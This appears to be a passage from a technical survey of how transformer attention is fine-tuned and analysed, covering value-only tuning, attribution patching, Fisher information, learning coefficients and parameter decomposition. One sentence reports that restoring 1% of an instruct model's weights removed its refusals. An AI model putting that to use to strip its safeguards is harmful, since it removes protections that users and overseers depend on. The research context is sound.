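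In *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism*, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2024) tuned the matrices separately. The table gives percent accuracy at rank 8 on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | W_Q | W_K | W_V | W_Q and W_K | W_Q and W_V | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 74.9 | 73.3 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
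| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 66.0 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

W_K and W_V have the same shape in each model, so the number of trainable parameters can't explain the gap between them. A more likely reason is that fine-tuning W_V can change what a head writes, while fine-tuning W_K can only redirect attention among things the head already writes. The gap was much smaller on some other tasks. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.5% at recognising duplicate questions with W_V fine-tuned and 84.5% with W_K fine-tuned.

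The evidence that tuning W_V is an efficient way to learn a task is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects in-context learning. Two studies suggest that part of the protection may come from avoiding the MLPs. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in sequence. Tuning only the attention matrices taught one model the new tasks with no loss on held-out ones. In another model, LLaVA-NeXT, the same tuning lowered the held-out score by 7.7 points, less than half the loss from tuning the MLPs.

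*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts, training W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O or parts of the MLPs separately. Models learned the fewest new facts when only attention matrices were trained, and forgetting depended on how many facts the model learned, whichever part was frozen. This suggests that freezing a matrix reduces forgetting mainly by limiting what the model learns. But both studies measured the loss of other skills and knowledge, and neither measured in-context learning separately.

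### Training the query and key matrices on examples

Changing the QK circuit can improve in-context learning. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) raised few-shot accuracy by tuning only W_Q and W_K. Their training prompts contained four labelled examples. The loss penalised attention from the last token to wrong labels and rewarded attention to correct ones, without using the model's answer. They applied it only to heads that already put most of their attention on the labels. They call these induction heads, although the definition is closer to that of Gao and Gao's readers. With 512 training prompts per dataset, average accuracy on eight classification tasks rose from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 50.1% to 67.7% in GPT2-XL.

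Cho and colleagues also counted these heads during training. The penalty for wrong labels spread attention out and reduced the number of these heads, while the reward increased it. Training with either term alone made Llama-3-8B less accurate. Applying the loss to every head, which pushes them all to attend to labels, cut the gain from 13.6 points to 3.8. Few-shot classification therefore also depends on heads with functions other than attending to labels.

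The benefit was specific to the training task, much as the linear theory predicts for an added few-shot loss. The next table gives few-shot accuracy in percent on the training dataset and on others. The ordinary version used LoRA and a loss on the model's answers.

| Model | Before tuning | Attention loss: same / other datasets | Ordinary loss: same / other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 | 72.5 / 64.3 | 78.3 / 61.7 |
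| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.6 | 78.2 / 67.2 | 78.3 / 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75.3 | 79.6 / 65.0 | 82.1 / 62.2 |

Both methods made the models worse at learning other tasks from examples, even though every training prompt contained examples. Models trained with the attention loss kept more of this ability, but all except the 14-billion-parameter model also learned the target task less well.

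### Overwritten or overshadowed?

The fully tuned linear layer has lost the information in A, and no change to the prompt can recover it. Language models seem to lose less. Jiang and colleagues computed each test task's function vector in the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's residual stream. This raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, by 7.3 points on average. In one run, subtracting the function vector of the most recently trained task raised HellaSwag accuracy from 39.5% to 49.1%. They conclude that new tasks overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

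They chose the best of five layers for adding the vector, which makes the recovery look somewhat larger than it would with a layer fixed in advance. They also tried to prevent the damage during training, with one penalty for changes in the outputs of function-vector heads and another that kept the model's predictions close to those it made with the original function vector. After training on a sequence of classification tasks with these penalties, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 53.2 with examples, compared with 27.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.4 before fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that a model can learn the new tasks and keep its few-shot ability, but because the penalties were applied together, it doesn't show how much the function-vector heads themselves mattered.

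Instruction tuning can also hide an ability without erasing it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, asked models to find a sentence in a long text. Most chat models did worse than the pretrained models they came from, but only when the prompt used the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The template shifted attention away from the user's text, and shifting it back by hand raised recall to 93.8%. Since the parameters were the same with and without the template, fine-tuning can't have erased the ability. Gao and Gao's finding that label-retrieval heads still work after instruction tuning is consistent with this.

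How much attention changes is a poor guide to what fine-tuning has done. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment, translation and question answering. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the most important ones for the task, with importance estimated from gradients and checked by patching. Few of the important heads were induction heads. The overlap between the two groups, as a share of the heads in either group, ranged from zero to 17%. In three of the four models it was highest for question answering, where the answer is in the text.

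Li and colleagues didn't test few-shot prompts, so these figures don't show whether the induction heads still worked. They found that fine-tuning on one task hurt another more when both relied on the same components, and that freezing the shared components recovered part of the lost performance. Value-only tuning also freezes parameters to protect other tasks, but it freezes the same matrices in every head, whether or not other tasks need them.

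## Measuring which parameter directions affect the output

The fine-tuning experiments trained or froze whole matrices, but a single matrix in one head can change in tens of thousands of independent directions. A change of the same size can have no effect on any output or alter the predictions sharply, depending on its direction. Researchers measure these effects with gradients, curvature and random perturbations, and these methods can give conflicting results.

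### Changes of basis

Take any invertible d_h × d_h matrix G, and replace W_Q with G W_Q and W_K with (G⁻¹)ᵀ W_K. The two changes cancel in the product:

(G W_Q)ᵀ (G⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ Gᵀ (G⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Replacing W_Q with G W_Q and W_K with G⁻ᵀ W_K, where G is an invertible d_h × d_h matrix, changes the queries and keys but leaves every attention score the same. G has d_h² entries, so in a model with d = 512 and d_h = 64, 4,096 of the 65,536 numbers in a head's W_Q and W_K are redundant. W_V and W_O have the same freedom, because replacing them with G W_V and W_O G⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged.

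Rotary position encoding removes most of this freedom from W_Q and W_K. A rotation now separates the two matrices, so changes to them cancel only if they commute with the rotation at every distance. The rotation acts on 32 planes, and the only matrices that commute with it rotate and rescale each plane separately. Such a matrix has two free numbers per plane, or 64 in total instead of 4,096. W_V and W_O keep their full freedom. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that for almost all parameter values, the only other redundancy in a rotary attention layer is the order of its heads. They suggest that rotary encoding became popular partly because it lets the same number of parameters represent more functions, though the count doesn't show that the extra functions are useful.

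Redundant directions can distort gradient-based measurements. Multiplying W_Q by ten and dividing W_K by ten leaves the model's output unchanged, but it makes the gradient of W_Q ten times smaller and that of W_K ten times larger. If both gradients started with norm 1, their combined norm rises from about 1.4 to about 10. Some methods for shrinking models remove the heads with the smallest gradients. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves that rescaling heads in this way can produce any ranking of them by gradient size without changing the model's predictions.

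Kim also tested this on trained models. In 66 comparisons on text classifiers, a median of one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three after rescaling. In the most extreme pruning test, 22 heads were removed from each of two scalings of the same classifier. Four of the 22 differed, and the pruned versions had accuracies of 94.84% and 50.92%. These rescalings were deliberate, and the paired matrices in eight public models were already nearly balanced, needing factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. However, some compression methods rescale matrices just before pruning.

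### Singular vectors as channels between heads

The products W_QK and W_OV don't depend on G, so researchers often look for meaningful directions there. Singular value decomposition writes W_QK as a sum of at most d_h rank-one matrices σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. The vectors u_k are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and so are the vectors v_k. The attention score then becomes

s_ij = (1/√d_h) Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

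Each term is a possible channel because an earlier head that writes along v_k at position j changes the score by an amount that depends on σ_k and on how much of u_k the current position contains. W_OV splits in the same way into directions that the head reads and directions that it writes. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head as a gate that depends on both matrices, where information moves between two tokens when they match a strong pair of directions in W_QK and the source token also contains a direction that W_OV reads strongly.

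A large singular value shows only that a head would respond to a direction if something wrote along it. *Talking Heads* tests whether GPT-2 Small uses such directions to pass information between heads in the name-completion task, where the correct answer is "Mary" and not "John". A "mover" head copies the name it attends to, and four "inhibition" heads in earlier layers keep it from attending to "John". In one inhibition head, one of the 64 components of W_OV had a composition score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average. The researchers set the singular value of the best-matching component to zero in one inhibition head at a time. This generally lowered the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although the change had little effect for one of the four heads.

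The components with the largest singular values were not the most important. In the intact model, the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one was about 0.7. This difference fell to 0.3 when each inhibition head kept only its best-matching component, and to 0.04 when each kept only the component with the largest singular value. The researchers also replaced one inhibition head's output with multiples of a single direction. Some multiples made the mover head attend less to the first name and others less to the second, whatever the names were, so the channel carries a position in the text. Other components and random heads didn't have this effect.

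Three such components also helped GPT-2 Small find the item missing from a repeated list. Setting them by hand raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. The settings depended on the correct answer's position in the list, so the intervention shows what the channel controls but isn't a practical way to improve the model.

The same analysis found no dominant component between a previous-token head and an induction head. This may be because an induction head has to distinguish thousands of tokens, which one or two directions can't do. Singular vectors are also limited because they must be perpendicular, which the directions a model uses need not be. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), rank-one pieces found by training described a toy induction model more compactly than singular components did.

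Other heads fit the channel picture better. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports that heads which pick out list items of a given kind use only a low-rank part of their query-key matrices. *Beyond Components* (2025) changed which pronoun a model predicted by swapping the values along gender-related OV directions. But the intervention also multiplied the singular values for those directions by 20, so it shows that they can affect the prediction but is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them.

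### First order: gradient times activation difference

Patching every component separately takes one forward pass for each. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If z is an activation on the original prompt and z′ is its value on the other prompt, the estimated change in the loss L, or in any other measure of the output, is

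(z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. For a head's output o_i, the derivative is the upstream gradient g_i. Scaling W_Q up and W_K down by the same factor doesn't change the estimate for a query, because the difference in the query grows by that factor and the gradient shrinks by it.

The estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate between z and z′, and this assumption can be badly wrong in a softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first scores 8 higher, so it gets 0.9997 of the attention. Patching the first position's key lowers its score by 12, and its share falls to 0.018. But near the starting point, the share changes by only 0.0003 for each unit of score, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.004 when the real fall is 0.98.

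The method also misses positions that could gain attention. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a position with a small attention share α gets a large share only after its score rises by about log(1/α), or 6.9 when α = 0.001. The initial gradient barely reflects this potential gain.

Kramár and colleagues fix the problem for queries and keys by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched vector, then multiplying the change in each share by the gradient for that share. In the example, this method uses the true fall of 0.98. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it corrected the rankings of many components that the plain method had placed far too low.

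The estimate can also be far off when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the two effects are 1.0 and −0.9, the total is 0.1, but a 10% error that turns −0.9 into −0.99 reduces the estimated total to 0.01. The self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured produces opposing effects of this kind. To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, setting the gradient through a different layer to zero each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

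The accuracy of the plain estimate varies in practice. In one comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in real patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. It is safer to use attribution patching as a filter and then actually patch the highest-ranked components. This removes false positives but can't recover a component that the filter missed.

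### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replace the gradient at z with its average along a straight line from z to z′:

(z′ − z) · (1/T) Σ_t ∂L/∂z at a fraction (t − ½)/T of the way, for t = 1 to T

In the softmax example, the score advantage goes from 8 to −4. With T = 4, the method takes gradients at the interval midpoints 6.5, 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5 and predicts a fall of 1.005, much closer to the true 0.98. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the error shrinks as 1/T² with midpoints and as 1/T with interval endpoints. The paper's version moves the model's whole input along the line so that the same T backward passes cover every component. The average is then no longer exact for any single component, even with many steps.

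In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues combine integrated gradients with the singular vectors of a head's W_QK to explain why the head attends to a particular position. They split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and project each output onto each singular direction. They use integrated gradients to rank these pieces by their effect on the share of attention the position receives, then remove them in that order until the share falls below a threshold. For rotary models, they first rotate the residual stream vectors so that the same W_QK applies at all distances between tokens.

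In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most of the signals the researchers found used a single singular direction. Removing some of these signals often affected name completion, even though the residual stream kept a cosine similarity of almost 0.99 with the original. Many signals had no clear meaning. By the researchers' statistical test, short descriptions written by a language model fitted 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

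Trained masks now find the components needed for a task better than either gradient method. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026, *Matryoshka attribution*) give every component a score, choose at random how many components to leave intact, and patch the rest. They then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. They prove that the first training step is equivalent to a form of gradient times activation difference, and that one step gives integrated gradients on average, so the improvement over these methods comes from further training.

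On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, so the ratio of the two scores overstates how much more of the computation the method finds. Arora and colleagues also applied the method to parameters. Restoring 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their values before instruction tuning stopped the model from refusing requests, while its other abilities remained.

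### Second order: Fisher information

Gradients measure how a chosen output changes. To measure how much any prediction changes when the parameters θ move by u, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

K(u) = average over prompts of KL(predictions at θ, predictions at θ + u)

K is zero at u = 0 and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term. The leading term is

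K(u) ≈ ½ uᵀ F u

where F, the matrix of second derivatives of K at u = 0, is the Fisher information. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue says how fast the predictions change along that direction. Suppose a model's only parameter is the log-odds of answering "yes", and it gives "yes" a probability p. Then F = p(1 − p). Raising the log-odds by 0.2 changes the predictions by about 0.005 nats if p is 0.5, but by only 0.0002 if p is 0.99.

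Redundant directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. For the head described above, with d = 512 and d_h = 64, at least 8,192 of F's 131,072 eigenvalues are zero, or at least 4,160 with rotary encoding. F has about 17 billion entries for this head, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues or just their sum, the trace.

Curvature is harder to analyse for W_Q and W_K than for W_V. With the attention pattern fixed, a head's output is linear in W_V. For a single attention layer with a squared-error loss, *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) shows that the second derivatives for W_V have a structure like those of an MLP. W_Q and W_K are multiplied together inside a softmax, which adds terms to their second derivatives. The most complicated terms appear in the mixed derivatives, taken with respect to both matrices.

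### The local learning coefficient

F describes the predictions only close to the trained parameters. The local learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with redundant parameters. As ε approaches zero, the volume of the set of nearby parameters with K below ε shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

If a model has two parameters, u and v, and K = (u + v)², only their sum matters, so the model stays the same if one rises and the other falls by the same amount. The parameters with K < ε form a strip around the line u + v = 0. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, while its length within a fixed neighbourhood hardly changes. Its area therefore shrinks like ε^½, halving when ε falls by a factor of four, so λ = ½ although there are two parameters.

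In this case the coefficient is half the rank of F and adds nothing to it. Other loss functions separate the two.

| K(u, v) | Eigenvalues of F at zero | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 4 and 0 | ½ |
| u² + v⁴ | 2 and 0 | ¾ |
| u² v² | 0 and 0 | ½ |

In the third row, F is the same for v as for a parameter with no effect. The last row resembles an attention head whose query and key matrices are each a single number, where both numbers are zero and their best product is also zero. F is zero there, but large changes to both numbers would still affect the predictions.

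Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model. The standard estimate comes from many random parameter settings near the trained one. The sampling favours settings with a low loss, and a penalty on distance keeps them nearby. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained parameters)

where n is the number of data points and β sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. If K is exactly quadratic, a direction with eigenvalue μ contributes ½ tμ / (1 + tμ), where t grows with the strength of that preference and with the distance allowed. A direction with tμ = 100 contributes 0.495, and one with tμ = 0.01 contributes 0.005. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions that the data pin down.

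### Learning coefficients of separate heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of the local learning coefficient for parts of a model. They sampled the parameters of one head at a time and kept the rest fixed. Their model was an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each, trained on ordinary text and code.

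The heads' coefficients started out similar and then diverged. Automatically grouping the second-layer heads by their curves matched a separate classification by behaviour. By the end of training, induction heads had low coefficients, and heads that memorised common sequences of tokens had high ones. Among the memorising heads, those with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more sequences. A low coefficient therefore doesn't mean a head is unimportant. The induction head in Muşat and colleagues' simplified model, for instance, needs only three numbers.

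The coefficients also depend on the data used to measure the loss. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on the full training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient when the loss was measured only on code. Ablation supported this difference, as the same head was more important for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

The theory behind these numbers assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true coefficients are also unknown, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the values.

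### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a head's learning coefficient would begin to change if the data contained slightly more of a particular pattern. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, calculate it for single tokens from the same kind of random samples, again varying one head at a time. If L is a sample's overall loss and ℓ is its loss on one token in one context, the susceptibility is

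χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where the covariance runs over the samples. Baker and colleagues then subtract each head's average over all tokens. A negative result means that changes to the head which raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on this token, so the head seems to support the prediction. A positive result means that changes which harm the model overall tend to make this token more likely, so the head seems to suppress it.

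For a similar two-layer model with 3 million parameters, they used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in a table of susceptibilities with one row per token and one column per head. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and reflected whether a token started or ended a word.

The second component linked induction in the data to the induction circuit in the model. It contrasted induction patterns with word endings in the data. Among the model's attention heads, it had one sign for the two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token, and the opposite sign for all the others. The same split appeared in four models trained from different random initializations.

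This component explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The researchers could recognise the circuit because earlier work had identified its heads. Still, the consistency across training runs makes a coincidence unlikely. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M and found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as brackets in functions and words that begin a sentence. About half of these groups matched features from sparse autoencoders.

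### A test in Pythia-1B

If these measurements show what a component does, they should change when the component's causal role changes. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on all 144 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B at 154 points in training. The model's task was to close nested brackets of several types in the right order. They first used only ablation and patching to identify 26 components that carry out the task.

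For each component, they measured how ablating it changed the model's predictions and compared this with three local quantities. The Fisher trace adds up the component's sensitivity over all its parameter directions. The soft count is the quadratic estimate of the learning coefficient, with a very large t. The gain Fisher measures how the predictions respond when the component's whole output becomes slightly larger or smaller. The table gives median rank correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

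| Local quantity | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Soft count | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.51 mostly reflects a trend across the whole model. A component's Fisher trace correlated almost as strongly with the median ablation effect of all the components as with the component's own ablation effect. The gain Fisher is far more specific to each component, but a close match with ablation is much less surprising for it, because it measures the effect of shrinking a component's output slightly and ablation shrinks that output to zero.

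The soft count followed a component's own effect better than the general trend, except in the bracket circuit, which contains the components that mattered most. Its correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can become more influential by writing more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged.

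They also found little reason to go beyond second order. When they restricted the samples to parameters that preserved the model's predictions, higher-order terms typically changed the learning-coefficient estimate by about 0.03%. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size, which was enough to change the predictions. It is unclear how much this affects the earlier results from smaller models.

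Measuring components one at a time, like ablating them one at a time, also misses how they can back each other up. The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another. The sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of ablating all eight together.

Bracket matching is also quite different from few-shot learning. The model has to keep track of open brackets, but the prompt contains no worked examples of a new task. Even on brackets in natural contexts, the rank correlation between components' learning coefficients and their ablation effects was only 0.16 at the end of training, compared with 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings.

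## Splitting attention matrices into separately used parts

Fisher information, learning coefficients and ablation all measure parts that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as a head or an MLP, whereas parameter decomposition tries to find the parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and trains them so that the model needs only a few on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination. So if two subcomponents can replace each other, at least one of them must count as needed.

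A subcomponent u vᵀ turns an input x into (v · x) u. It reads along v and writes along u.

### A small example

Suppose the model only ever multiplies the matrix W = [2 0; 0 1] by two inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1). Singular value decomposition splits W into [2 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1], and computing the output for (1, 1) requires both pieces.

The matrices [2 −2; 0 0] and [0 2; 0 1] also have rank one and add up to W. On (1, 0), the first gives the correct output, (2, 0), and the second gives zero. On (1, 1), the first gives zero and the second gives the correct output, (2, 1). One piece now produces the whole output for each input, so removing all or part of the other changes nothing.

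Singular value decomposition depends only on the matrix, and its directions must be perpendicular. The second split depends on which inputs occur and, in a full network, on what later layers do with the output. A parameter decomposition can have more pieces than the matrix's rank. With inputs in three different directions, W would need a third piece, and the pieces an input didn't need could no longer all output zero. The split would then work only if later layers ignored those nonzero outputs.

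### From random to adversarial ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced an earlier method in which every component took up as much memory as the whole network. The earlier method also required a guess at how many components each input uses. In the newer one, small trained networks give each subcomponent c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

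m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The loss has three main terms:

- Faithfulness is the squared difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.
- Reconstruction is the difference between the original model's output and its output with the rescaled subcomponents.
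- Minimality is the sum of g_c^p over all subcomponents, for some positive p. Without it, training could set every importance to 1 and never remove anything.

Removing all the unneeded subcomponents together would be a weaker test than setting their strengths at random. If one subcomponent adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though the model uses both. A decomposition could also have one subcomponent for each training text, chosen to give the right output on that text alone. Such a lookup table would pass the weaker test without explaining how the model works. It would fail with random strengths, because the subcomponents for other texts would be partly active and distort the output.

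Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models this way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the approach to a language model and added adversarial ablation, because random ablation can miss serious errors. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents affect a logit, with 50 adding 0.1 and 50 subtracting 0.1. Random ablation strengths typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but keeping the first 50 and removing the others shifts it by 5. The newer method therefore has a second reconstruction term, for which an optimiser picks the values of r_c that do the most damage.

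Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because the 100 small effects in the same example might be harmless noise that would never line up in ordinary use of the model. So when the researchers test a finished decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same strengths for every text in a batch, which forces it to find systematic faults.

The newer method also penalises subcomponents that are often necessary for the model's output. One that is necessary on half of all tokens receives a larger penalty than two that are each necessary on a quarter. This helps separate unrelated computations that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix.

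### Induction in a toy transformer

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied the random version to a transformer with two attention layers of one head each. Every sequence contained a marker token twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker.

The decomposition recovered the two steps of an induction circuit. W_Q and W_K each needed one subcomponent per layer, as did W_V in the first layer. The second layer's W_V needed 11, with about five active at a time. The researchers think this is because that matrix has to convey which of 128 tokens followed the marker.

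The marker makes this much easier than ordinary induction, because the second layer only has to detect one token. The decomposed model reproduced the original model's output and second-layer attention much better than the original's first-layer attention, possibly because the first-layer differences lie at positions that don't affect the answer.

### A four-layer language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into subcomponents. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

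| Subcomponents | Loss (nats) | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using 2% of the subcomponents is enough for recognisable behaviour, but the loss of 0.23 nats is substantial. The decomposition is also fragile under adversarial ablation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore destroys the model's predictions.

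Robustness matters because it would let researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. The study of bracket closing found a set that was not robust, which shows that a short list of sufficient parts can be a very incomplete account of a computation. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.55. The researchers found 14 subcomponents that still predicted ">" without the rest, but the prediction failed completely when an optimiser chose which of the others to restore.

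Nobody has established how much robustness is enough. The researchers suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people might realistically perform. Even a fully robust decomposition may not be unique. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. They think many different decompositions could be equally faithful to the model.

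### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wider network that imitates an MLP while using few of its units at a time. Transcoders trained in the usual way raised the model's loss more than the decomposition did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. The decomposition had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each MLP's output.

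When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, replacing all four MLPs with the best ones raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition. But these transcoders had learned from the original model's activations. When each one instead received inputs containing the errors of those before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 nats, while the decomposition did about as well as before. This is good evidence that the decomposition stays closer to what the MLPs compute.

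With eight times as many subcomponents available, training still used between 6,500 and 7,000 by the measure in this test. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the units they had, often by splitting one unit's role among several.

### Previous-token attention across heads

The study examines attention most closely in the second layer, which has six heads. One head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to it.

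Decomposing the query matrices of all six heads together allows one subcomponent to act in several heads. It reads a single direction v_q from the stream and writes a different vector u_q^h in each head h. Key subcomponents work the same way. Apart from the factor of √d_h, a pair adds

(v_q · x_i) (u_q^h · R_(j−i) u_k^h) (v_k · x_j)

to head h's score, where R is the rotation from rotary encoding. The middle factor can vary with both the head and the distance.

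One pair of query and key subcomponents accounted for most of the attention to recent tokens. The model needed the query subcomponent on 97% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, and the middle factor was largest at short distances in most heads. Ablating this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

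The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, which makes different heads attend to these tokens at different distances. Other behaviours are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, a pair that connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" acts mainly in one head and weakly in a second.

Value and output subcomponents also span several heads, but the heads don't all move the same information. The parts of the stream they read overlapped about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less, and the parts they write to overlapped slightly more than random. The researchers take this as weak evidence that different heads carry different parts of the information, which would let them together copy more about the previous token than one head's 128-dimensional values can hold.

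### Are heads the wrong unit?

These results are a good reason not to treat each head as a separate mechanism. Ablating the strongest previous-token head would remove only part of the behaviour and would also disrupt that head's attention to punctuation.

But they don't show that the heads depend on one another. Suppose two heads independently learned to attend to the previous token, and both their queries read the same direction v. If they write a_1 and a_2, stacking these into one longer vector and pairing it with v gives a single rank-one matrix. The minimality term then counts one subcomponent instead of the two it would count if the heads were kept separate. The method therefore tends to find a shared part whether or not the heads depend on each other.

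Heads also remain a real division in the computation because each has its own softmax, so more attention to one position means less for others only within that head. A sensible compromise is to use subcomponents to explain why a model attends to a token and heads to explain how it divides its attention among tokens.

The choice of layer adds some doubt. The decomposition uses only 848 subcomponents there, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers. The researchers suspect their decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often.

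### Editing one subcomponent

One subcomponent in the third layer's MLP was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. When the researchers replaced its write vector with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on other text, and compared the edit with LoRA. With only 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the hand edit near emoticons but a worse one on other text. With 947 examples, LoRA's trade-off was better on both. But the hand edit needs no labelled examples. The researchers deliberately chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents, and they edited an MLP, so the experiment doesn't show that attention can be changed as easily.

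### Tests on larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026, *Weights Read and Write Features*) applied the adversarial method to one matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method in two tests. In the first, a language model saw four texts on which one subcomponent was active and one text on which a different subcomponent was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Chance accuracy was 0.20. In the second, they removed the subcomponents with the largest estimated effects on a chosen feature and measured what share of the resulting change fell on that feature. They divided this share by the share from removing random subcomponents, so a ratio of 1 is no better than chance.

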